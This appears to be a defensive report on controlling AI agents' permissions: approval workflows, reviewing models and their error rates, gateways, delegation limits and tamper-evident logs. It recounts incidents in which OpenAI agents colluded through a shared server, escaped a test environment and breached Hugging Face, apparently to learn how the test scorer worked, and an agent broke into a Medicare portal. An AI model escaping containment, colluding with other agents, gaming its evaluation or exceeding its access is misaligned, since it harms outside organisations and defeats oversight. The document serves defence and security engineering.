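| Purpose | Ask a supplier about a mismatch on its own invoice |
| Recipient | The contact address in that supplier's record |
| Content | A fixed template with the invoice number and the disputed quantity or price; no attachments or bank details |
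| Volume | At most 20 emails a day |
| Expiry | 30 days after approval |
| Approvers | Head of accounts payable and a security specialist |

The company then creates version 2 of the manifest. This version has to change the agent's purpose as well as its list of tools, because version 1 ruled out contact with suppliers. It should also end the advance approval for extra reading tools, because the condition for that approval no longer holds.

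A tool may change after reviewers approve it, so the gate should compare the tool's hashes with those in the grant whenever the agent loads it, and treat any difference as a new request. A tool on a publisher's server can change without its hashes changing, so the company also needs to repeat the behaviour tests for it.

Splitting a request can also defeat a review. An agent might ask to save reports in a shared folder, and a week later ask for a scheduled job that emails everything in that folder. Each request looks less serious than a request for an email tool, but together they have much the same effect. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the agent may just be asking for whatever it needs next.

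Reviewers should consider an agent's recent requests along with its pending ones. Claude Code's reviewing model similarly treats a chain of commands as a single action. Anthropic also observes that one earlier approval of a similar action does not establish a pattern, so it is a poor reason to approve the next request.

### How carefully people review requests

Many organisations already rely on human approval when an agent goes beyond its scope. In the Token Security survey reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 38% of respondents required it, making it the most common response. Token Security helped to write the questions.

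That figure describes policy and doesn't measure how carefully people follow it. It also doesn't show whether approval comes before the action, as a gate requires, or afterwards. The survey also found that 53% of respondents let agents work alone on low-risk tasks but kept human review for higher-risk ones, which is a sensible division if the reviewers pay attention.

Coding agents provide some of the best evidence on how carefully people review approval requests, because these agents ask for permission so often. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. Some of those rejections were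 probably about design preferences rather than safety.

Approval fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. To test for it, Anthropic had an outside research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

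The study probably exaggerates how careless people are in real work. The testers worked in a special environment with nothing of their own at risk, and they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The decline over a session is still a serious warning for anyone who plans to send hundreds of requests to the same few reviewers.

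People who tire of prompts may also switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An organisation should therefore prevent users from disabling its gate, but it also has to keep requests few enough for people to tolerate.

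Users who stop approving individual steps may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on another Anthropic study, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting may work well for a programmer watching an agent edit code, but it is much less useful for an invoice agent that sends emails unattended.

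### Evidence from software teams

Software teams faced a similar problem before agents existed. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, studied whether approval by people outside a team makes changes safer. Its report *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) describes a survey of technology professionals that compared formal approval by a change board or senior manager with lighter processes. The report draws on six years of work and data from over 31,000 professionals, and uses cluster analysis to group teams by performance.

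In DORA's survey, respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that more formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow teams down, which leads them to release larger batches of changes less often and causes more changes to fail. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

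A survey like this can't show that the approvals caused the poor performance. An organisation with fragile systems may add approvals because its changes keep failing, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to problems this way. The research also predates today's agents and measured how well teams delivered software, not how many security breaches they prevented.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, analysed over a million changes that financial firms made to live systems in 2019. Its paper *Implementing technology change* reports that change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

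Major changes are inherently harder, and teams may have fixed their worst problems before going to the board, so the higher incident rate does not show that the boards were useless. But a board that never refuses anything provides little assurance, and the FCA questioned whether boards were an effective check. It also found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer problems, so abandoning oversight would be a mistake. Similarly, Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but that sending every change to a board was not.

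DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests to catch faults early. The review satisfies separation of duties if the reviewer did not write the change. The change board can then concentrate on coordination and decisions that involve business trade-offs.

Agents can fit into this arrangement, but another agent should not replace the human colleague as reviewer. An engineer who knows the invoice system could review a tool that reads records of returned goods. The email tool needs review by a wider group because it affects suppliers and confidential records, and an engineer may not know which messages accounts staff are allowed to send.

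### How much reviewing is manageable

As an illustration, if 200 agents each make three requests a day and each review takes four minutes, reviewing them all takes 40 hours a day. That is full-time work for five people, each deciding 120 requests. If the organisation authorises 90% of the requests in advance, reviewers see 60 a day and need four hours.

The real saving would probably be smaller, because the remaining requests are the difficult ones. Nobody can examine test results and a revised manifest for an email tool in four minutes. If the 60 remaining requests take an average of 20 minutes each, reviewers need 20 hours a day to handle them. This halves the workload instead of cutting it by 90%, but it gives reviewers time to think about each decision.

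Firm boundaries can reduce the number of approval requests by letting an agent work freely within them. Anthropic found that sandboxing Claude Code reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. An organisation should look for similar boundaries before asking overloaded reviewers to work faster.

### Automatic validators and reviewing models

A validator is a fixed script that checks whether something meets an organisation's standards, with no need for human approval. *Knowledge Activation* proposes putting validators inside skills, so that an agent can check its work immediately instead of opening a ticket and waiting. The agent can have more freedom as validators cover more of the organisation's rules.

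Validators work well for the factual parts of a request. For the email tool, a script could confirm that the hashes match, that the publisher is on the approved list, that the grant has an expiry date and that the only permitted recipients are addresses in supplier records. It would give the same result every time, however persuasively the agent wrote. But it could not determine whether the company should let an agent question suppliers at all.

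If an agent can revise its own skills, it could change a validator stored inside a skill along with the procedure, and then pass its own test. Validators for new tools or permissions should therefore run from a location the agent cannot edit.

*Knowledge Activation* reports a trial at Yahoo with 87 skills. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers said they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week. This result is encouraging for productivity, but it doesn't show how often the validators approved something dangerous or refused something harmless.

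Anthropic has published such error rates for its reviewing model. The model works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about anything the filter has flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
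| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to scope expansion because it comes from agents that actually exceeded their instructions. It is also the least certain because it represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

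False alarms can outnumber real ones even at these low rates. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, the model would block about eight of them and allow two, and it would also block about 40 harmless actions. If a person had to review every block, five out of six would be false alarms, which would soon cause the same fatigue as before. This is a good reason to let the agent try a safer method first and involve a person only after repeated blocks.

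In the later study with paid testers, the reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the testers blocked 143. The testers caught only six commands that the model had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. A tired person adds little as a second check, although the result might be different for a specialist with plenty of time and few requests.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another model also graded the harm.

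Deliberate attacks are a harder test for a reviewing model. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, inserted invented attacks into records of coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model, it missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one caught. An update to a reviewing model can therefore introduce new errors, so the organisation should treat it as a change that needs testing.

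All these figures concern individual commands. Approving a new tool is usually a bigger decision, because the agent can keep using the tool until the grant expires. Wrongly approving an email tool, for example, could allow 20 bad emails a day for a month, rather than just one. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems and does not consider auto mode a replacement for careful review of critical infrastructure.

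A reviewing model should therefore be able to refuse a request or flag a concern, but not approve a reviewed or restricted change. For the email tool, validators would first check the hashes and terms so that an incomplete request never reaches a person. The model could then check whether the requested permission matches the original instruction, and the head of accounts payable and the security specialist would decide.

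## Enforcing the approved scope outside the agent

The grant for the invoice agent's email tool allows at most 20 emails a day, and only to addresses in suppliers' records. The grant is only a file, so something else has to check every email against its terms and block any that break them. The agent must not be able to alter or skip that check.

### Why the check belongs outside the agent

An agent may ignore an instruction in its prompt, so the prompt cannot enforce the approved scope. Developers also build guardrails into agents, such as output filters or a step in which the model criticises its own work. Kaptein and colleagues point out that these guardrails run inside the agent's own process, so an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them. A security team also cannot audit or update them separately from the agent.

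AWS therefore recommends starting with deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning, which apply fixed rules, as validators do. Built-in guardrails are still useful because they reduce the number of bad attempts the outer controls must stop.

The main control outside the agent is a policy decision point, which determines whether a given request is allowed. It usually works with a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The gateway checks each call with the policy decision point, then forwards or blocks it. Separating the two lets an organisation keep one set of rules for many gateways.

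### One email, step by step

Suppose the invoice agent needs to ask a supplier why it charged for 120 boxes when 100 arrived. The model writes a request to use send_email, giving a recipient, an invoice number and the disputed quantity. The request goes to the gateway.

The gateway first checks which agent is calling. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. An API key, a kind of password for software, does not prove identity because anyone with a copy can use it. Standards such as SPIFFE give a running program a cryptographic identity. Another standard, DPoP, requires the caller to prove it holds a private key, so someone who steals only the access token cannot use it.

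This check is much weaker if an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's login, because the gateway cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. NIST suggests confining such agents to a sandbox or to hardened software that limits what they can do.

An agent may also change after its approval while its identity remains valid. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, calls this "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. To catch it, the company can link the agent's identity to one version of its manifest and have the gateway refuse calls if the live agent no longer matches that version.

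The policy decision point then compares the call with the terms in the manifest:

| Approved term | This call | Where the policy decision point gets the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: send_email 1.0 | Version 1.0 | Hashes of the live tool |
| Recipient: the supplier's recorded address | The recorded address | The supplier database |
| Content: fixed template | Invoice number and disputed quantity | The message itself |
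| Volume: at most 20 a day | Seventh email today | The gateway's own count |
| Expiry: 30 days after approval | Day 12 | A clock the agent cannot set |

None of these facts depends on what the agent reports. If the invoice contained a line directing queries to a new address, the agent might copy that address into its request, but the policy decision point would refuse the call because the supplier's record shows a different address. The supplier database is therefore part of the control, and the company must make sure the agent cannot edit it.

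If the call passes, a separate service issues a short-lived credential. For this email, the credential could be valid for 60 seconds and cover one message to one address. The service gives it to the email tool, not the model, so a hidden instruction cannot make the model reveal it. At 20 emails a day, there would be a usable credential for at most 20 minutes a day, whereas a permanent key would be usable all day.

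Developers often give agents long-lived keys because this is the fastest way to get a trial working. NIST warns that these keys often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs, and notes that existing standards already support credentials restricted to a narrow purpose and a particular service. Older access tokens tend to carry broad permissions, such as sending any email. A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, allows much more detailed permissions.

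The last check is on the network. The agent's program should be able to reach only the gateway and the model supplier's service, and only the email tool should be able to reach the mail server. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies recommended using strict lists of permitted destinations and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). Their recommendations were mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but those that deploy agents can use the same practices.

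The network check matters most when an agent bypasses the gateway. If the invoice agent could run code, it might write its own function to send email. The policy decision point could not refuse the request because it would never receive it. But the function would have no credential for the mail server, and the network would block its connection.

### When a component fails

A control that cannot complete its check should refuse the call, an approach engineers call failing closed. The company should decide how each component will do this before anything breaks:

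| Failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The gateway cannot confirm the agent's identity | Refuse the call |
| The policy decision point does not answer | Refuse after a fixed wait |
| The manifest is missing or its hash is wrong | Refuse the call and alert the owner |
| The credential service is down | Refuse the call, and never fall back on a permanent key |
| The network filter stops working | Block all outbound traffic |
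| The gateway cannot write to the log | Refuse every call that the manifest says it must log |

Failing closed makes the agent less reliable. If a call depends on four components that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all four work about 99.6% of the time, so the agent would be unavailable for nearly three hours in a 30-day month. This is a minor nuisance if the agent handles invoice queries. If an outage could cause harm, as with an agent that monitors hospital alarms, the organisation needs a person or simpler system ready to take over.

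Letting calls through when the policy decision point is slow would be dangerous. An agent stuck in a loop could flood it with requests until it stopped answering, and the agent's next call would then go through unchecked. A safer compromise is to reuse a recent decision for a few minutes, but only for reading data the agent is already allowed to see.

Some failures leave it unclear whether a call succeeded. The mail server might send a message but lose its connection before confirming delivery to the agent. The agent may then try again, and the supplier would receive two copies. The gateway can prevent this by giving each approved call a unique number and refusing to send a call with the same number again.

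### Passing authority to a helper

An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the authority the task needs, and it cannot pass on authority it does not have. If *P* is the parent's authority and *T* is what the task needs, the helper's authority *H* should satisfy

*H* ⊆ *P* ∩ *T*.

In words, every permission the helper receives must be in both sets. The invoice agent's manifest does not allow helpers, but suppose the company later approves one to check a single invoice:

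- *P* = {find invoice, read invoice, read order, read delivery, read supplier, read payments, send email}
- *T* = {read invoice, read order, read delivery, read returns}
- *P* ∩ *T* = {read invoice, read order, read delivery}

The helper cannot send email because its task does not require it. Records of returned goods would be useful, but the helper cannot read them because the invoice agent has no permission to read them. If the task requires them, someone has to approve that access first.

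Authority should keep shrinking if the helper delegates again. If it creates a second helper whose task needs {read order, read supplier}, the second helper receives only {read order}. The first helper cannot pass on permission to read supplier records because it does not have that permission itself, even though the invoice agent does.

The rule gives little protection if the parent agent decides what the task needs. It could claim that every task needs all of *P*, and each helper would then receive it. The company should instead define the permissions for each approved kind of helper in advance and store them where the agent cannot edit them.

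The helper's authority should also expire no later than its parent's. Copying a numerical limit to each helper multiplies the total allowed. If five helpers each inherited a limit of 20 emails a day, they could send 100 between them, so the gateway should count their emails against the parent's limit.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends recording each delegation in a signed statement of who authorised whom, when and with what scope. The database or tool that receives a request can then verify the whole chain of delegations without contacting a central registry, which is fast and works even if the registry is down. However, the chain may still look valid after someone has revoked one of the delegations, so each delegation needs a short expiry.

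The same principle applies to the first link, which often runs from a person to an agent. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* gives the example of an acquisition specialist who can access several document repositories. An agent that summarises documents from one repository may need only read access to a particular dataset. It should not inherit the specialist's permission to change records just because the specialist started it.

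Asking an existing specialist agent for help is a different case, and it is better to treat the specialist as a tool. Suppose the company also has a payments agent, and the invoice agent asks it to delay a payment. The invoice agent's manifest would have to list the payments agent, and the policy decision point would check each request. The payments agent would keep its own permissions, because it couldn't do its job with only the invoice agent's. It would also apply its own limits to each request, so that the invoice agent doesn't in effect control payments.

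### Rules about sequences of actions

The checks so far mostly cover one call at a time, but whether an action is acceptable can depend on the agent's earlier steps. The grant allows the invoice agent to question a supplier about a mismatch on that supplier's invoice. An email may have the right recipient and template even though the agent never compared the invoice with the order and delivery. To detect this, the policy decision point needs a record of what the agent has already done.

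Kaptein and colleagues call the full sequence of steps in a task an execution path. Each step has a type, such as a tool call or a delegation, along with its input and output. They define a policy as a function that takes four inputs and returns a probability. In simplified notation,

*v* = *f*(*a*, *h*, *n*, *s*),

where *a* is the agent's identity, *h* is the path so far, *n* is the proposed next action and *s* is the state of the organisation. The result *v* is the probability that the next action would violate the policy. The function is deterministic, so the same four inputs always give the same probability.

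A simple policy for the email could return 0 if the path shows that the agent read the invoice, the matching order and the delivery record, and that the quantities differ. Otherwise it would return 1, and the gateway would block the email. The state of the organisation matters for rules that cover several agents. For example, the bank with separate advisory and trading agents could use this state to block requests between them once the advisory agent has read about a confidential deal.

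Ordinary access control is a special case in which the policy ignores the agent's earlier steps. An agent either has permission to send email or does not, whatever it has read. Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as an action that a policy can trigger. The policy determines when to ask for approval and which earlier steps to show the reviewer, so that the reviewer does not have to search the whole history.

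They also propose a policy engine that keeps the expected number of violations across all agents below an agreed limit. This helps because small risks add up, even when each action looks safe on its own. If agents take 1,000 actions a day and each has a 0.1% chance of violating a policy, the organisation should expect about one violation a day.

Reliable probabilities are hard to find, and Kaptein and colleagues list risk calibration as an open problem. An organisation would do better to start with rules that return only 0 or 1, which require no estimates. It could add probabilities later if it has enough records to check them against.

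Path policies also take more computation to run than ordinary permissions. Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks with thousands of steps. Rereading the whole path before each step of a 1,000-step task would require almost 500,000 readings of earlier steps. Keeping a few labels, such as "has read bank details", and updating them after each step requires less computation. But labels are crude, so once the invoice agent had read a supplier's bank details, a rule based on that label might block a harmless email about missing boxes.

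Rules that cover several agents need an up-to-date shared record. Without one, two agents could check a joint limit at once, see room for one more email and each send one. The gateway can prevent this by reserving a place within the limit before it approves each email, though agents may then have to wait for one another.

Kaptein and colleagues warn that a path policy's restrictions may push an agent towards a path nobody anticipated. Their conceptual paper reports no experiments, so it does not establish how many violations path policies prevent or how much legitimate work they block. A company could begin with one or two rules for its most serious risks, and at first only record what each rule would have blocked while a person still approves the emails.

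### NIST's tenets for agent identity

NIST has begun to turn many of these ideas into official guidance. On 27 October 2026 it published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a blog post by three of its staff and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a not-for-profit research organisation.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), NIST's principles treat each agent as accountable in its own right, with an identity separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved when the stakes rise, and a record the agent cannot alter should show what it did. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, which is the main reason for having a policy decision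 point.

NIST intends organisations to use the tenets together. It considers the threat of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a malicious invoice could cause the invoice agent to request a payment, and the payments agent would be a confused deputy if it complied. Checking identities would not prevent this, because both agents are genuine. Biometric Update reports that the defence requires combining controlled delegation, least privilege, a separate policy and deterministic access decisions.

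NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The tenets are therefore a design target, and a company should be wary of any claim that a product satisfies all ten. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans to build example systems with commercial products and publish a practice guide.

The NCCoE began this work when standards were much less mature than is normal for such a project, according to NIST's Ryan Galluzzo in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026). Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), still included basic questions, such as how a company might identify its agents. Galluzzo says most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards, while a smaller group wanted something more radical.

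NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that is intended to carry information about authority along a chain of people and agents, so that the authority narrows at each step. Consumer services face a harder problem because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent. If the customer has shared a password, the shop may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

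### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is useful for judging controls outside the agent because OpenAI had several, including a restricted network.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. To limit the agents' contact with the internet, OpenAI gave them an internal server for downloading software packages. Many of the test and training environments used the same credential for this server.

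Two months earlier, in May, agents in training runs began using the shared credential to leave notes for one another on the package server, which they could do without exploiting a security flaw. The notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, some agents had exploited a weakness in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access.

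On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test did not need to stop. The server failed on 4 July, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared credential from new work and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

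The agents reached the internet again the next day through a different weakness. They found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and used them, along with other weaknesses, to break into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

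METR, a not-for-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Biometric Update reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had set up a communication channel, and that around 700 took part in the attack. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that the attack seemed mainly intended to reveal how the test's automatic scorer worked.

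Redwood Research (2026) explains that an agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI. It is more credible because it is unflattering to the company, but no outside investigator has confirmed all of it.

The incident shows that agents can escape through a permitted destination. OpenAI's network rules allowed agents to reach the package server, and they got out through it. Any service on the permitted list is part of the boundary, so it needs prompt security updates, a short list of permitted requests and tight limits on its own outbound connections. The invoice company's mail server needs the same controls.

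The shared credential also allowed far more than downloading packages. Separate read-only credentials would probably have prevented the first message board and made it easier to trace each agent's actions. They might not have prevented all communication, since agents found a way to pass messages in folder names after OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work.

A policy decision point controls only the credentials and tools that its organisation manages. It could not have controlled the Hugging Face credentials the agents found online, so only OpenAI's network boundary and Hugging Face's defences could have stopped the agents from using them. Short-lived credentials would have helped, because an expired credential no longer grants access, even if it remains in a public dataset.

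Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had warnings that it did not act on in time. An alert does not enforce anything if staff can let the activity continue without understanding it. An organisation should decide beforehand which events automatically suspend an agent, and an unexpected internet connection should be one of them. OpenAI concluded that its controls must be robust and independent of one another. In this incident, the package server was both a tool for the agents and part of the barrier around them, so compromising it weakened both.

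The incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents escape their limits. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. The models lacked the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review used in its products, and their task was to exploit security weaknesses. An internal research prototype carried out most of the activity, and Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it. OpenAI believes that the guardrails in its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, which is plausible but was not tested in the incident.

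However, some of the early behaviour came from more ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the linked files, so it tried to compromise the package server to reach them. A few days later, another agent that could not get a protein data file left a note asking other agents to upload it. These were training runs rather than normal use, but neither task was a test of hacking.

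## Logging changes of scope and the actions that follow

If a supplier complains in January about an email it received in November, the company needs a log to work out what happened. The log should record what the agent could do at the time, who or what had enlarged its scope, which approval covered the change, and how the agent used the added scope.

Ordinary logs mainly help show what an agent did. A mail server's log may show that an account sent a message at 14:32, but not that the account lacked permission to send email two weeks earlier. The company therefore needs two kinds of record. A scope-change record describes one change to what an agent can do, and an action record describes one attempt by the agent to use a tool, including attempts the gateway refuses.

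### Two records for the email tool

When the company adds the email tool to the invoice agent, the service that applies the change could write this scope-change record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | Change 2 |
| Time | 5 November 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| Agent | Invoice agent, by its own identifier |
| Change | Adds send_email 1.0, with hashes of its definition and package |
| Manifest version | 1 before, 2 after |
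| Origin | A refused call on 3 November; the agent's owner confirmed the need |
| Risk class | Restricted |
| Approved by | Head of accounts payable and a security specialist, by name |
| Evidence | Links to the grant and the sandbox results |
| Applied by | A deployment account that the agent cannot use |
| Expiry | 5 December 2026 |

Twelve days later, the agent emails the supplier about the missing boxes, and the gateway writes an action record:

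| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record number | Action 48213 |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 14:32:09 UTC |
| Agent and task | Invoice agent, task 611 |
| Task started by | The accounts clerk, by name |
| Parent agent | None |
| Manifest version | 2 |
| Tool | send_email 1.0, with the hash of the live definition |
| Inputs | Supplier's record number, invoice number, disputed quantity |
| Decision | Allowed; seventh email of the day |
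| Credential | Its serial number, never the credential itself |
| Result | Accepted by the mail server, with the server's message number |

The manifest version links the two records. An investigator who starts with the email finds version 2, then looks up the change that created version 2 and sees who approved it. The investigator can also start with the change and list every call to send_email under version 2 to see everything the agent did with the new tool. To find out what the agent was allowed to do at any other moment, the investigator finds the last scope change before that moment and opens the manifest it created. This works only if the company has kept every version of its manifests and tool definitions.

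Removing a tool needs a record too. When the grant expires on 5 December, the company should create version 3 without the email tool and log the change. Otherwise an investigator could conclude that the agent was still allowed to send email after that date.

Unapproved changes also belong in the log, with "none" in the approval field. The exact time of the change is often unknown, so the record should give the times of the last drift comparison that found nothing and the first that found the change. If these ran at 09:00 and 17:00, someone has to examine eight hours of the agent's actions. The manifest version would be misleading for those hours because the agent could do more than version 2 allowed. The hash of the live tool in each action record helps narrow down when the change happened.

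This logging depends on synchronised clocks. If the gateway's clock is two minutes ahead of the mail server's, an email can appear to leave before the gateway allowed it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires US agencies to synchronise the timestamps in their logs, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

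NIST's control AU-9 and the Five Eyes guidance both support keeping logs where an agent cannot write. An administrator, or an attacker who takes over the log server, may still be able to edit them. A tamper-evident log, commonly built as a hash chain, lets people detect later alteration or deletion.

Each entry in the chain has a hash that covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash. For entry number *i*,

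*h<sub>i</sub>* = *H*(*e<sub>i</sub>* ‖ *h<sub>i−1</sub>*),

where *e<sub>i</sub>* is the content of the entry, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Here is a short chain with invented four-character hashes (real SHA-256 hashes have 64 characters):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
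| 1 | Manifest version 2 adds send_email | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent reads an invoice | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Agent emails the supplier | b94a | 20d7 |
| 4 | Agent reads another invoice | 20d7 | e583 |

Suppose someone deletes entry 3 to hide the email. Entry 4 still gives 20d7 as the previous hash, but the entry before it is now entry 2, whose hash is b94a. A program that checks the chain will find the mismatch. Changing the recipient in entry 3 would also break the chain, because the altered entry would no longer produce 20d7.

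After deleting entry 3, a careful intruder could repair the chain by putting b94a into entry 4, calculating a new hash for it, such as 51f0, and doing the same for every later entry. A computer can do this for a million entries in seconds, and the chain would contain no mismatches. The only sign would be that the newest hash is 51f0 instead of e583. Deleting the newest entries is even easier. Without entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain, so the intruder doesn't have to recalculate anything.

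The company therefore has to keep a copy of the newest hash, with the number of entries, somewhere that neither the agent nor the log's administrators can write to. A separate cloud account with different administrators would do. If the log server sends a copy every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most the last minute of entries without leaving a mismatch. The company should add each new copy to the earlier ones instead of overwriting them, because an intruder who can replace the stored hash can hide the change.

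A hash chain does not show whether an entry was true when the gateway wrote it. It also cannot reveal an action that never reached the log, such as an email the agent sent without going through the gateway. Finding false entries and unlogged actions requires checking the log against a second source.

### Checking the agent's account

Agents usually finish a task with a summary of what they did. A model generates this summary in the same way as its other text, so it can be wrong. The invoice agent might report that it had contacted the supplier when the gateway had refused the email. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, argues that investigators should treat an agent's account as a claim, not evidence, and rely on the log of the system that received the action. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest, but the argument is sound. Similarly,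 the US cybersecurity agency CISA's Logging Reference Architecture treats the outputs of AI tools that analyse logs as derived data, not as authoritative records of events, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government* (2026).

For the invoice agent, the company can use the message number to match the gateway's records with the mail server's. If both have a record, the server accepted the email. If only the gateway has one, the email probably failed on the way. The most serious case is an email from the agent's account that appears only in the mail server's log, because something bypassed the gateway to send it.

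The company can make this comparison because it owns both systems. An agent that browses the web also acts on other organisations' systems, and those organisations may not know that an agent has visited.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and that it was supposed to use published statistics.

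The dates come mostly from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian Eastern time:

| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
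| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States. Recording times in UTC avoids this kind of confusion.

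OpenAI had records of the breach but searched them late, finding it only while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face incident. Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it.

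OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. In its email of 10 September, the company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in the later statement relayed by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the material the model had retrieved. In both, it said it had found no access to individual patients' records. An organisation that receives a notice like this should check its own logs first and treat the sender's findings as provisional.

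The receiving system's log may not be enough to show that a request came from an agent. In the same review, OpenAI found that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department. A model had also obtained configuration data and logs through a public crime-mapping tool in New South Wales, which supplies credentials to visitors' browsers. The logs of those two systems could well have shown requests that looked valid, and connecting those requests with an agent required OpenAI's own records.

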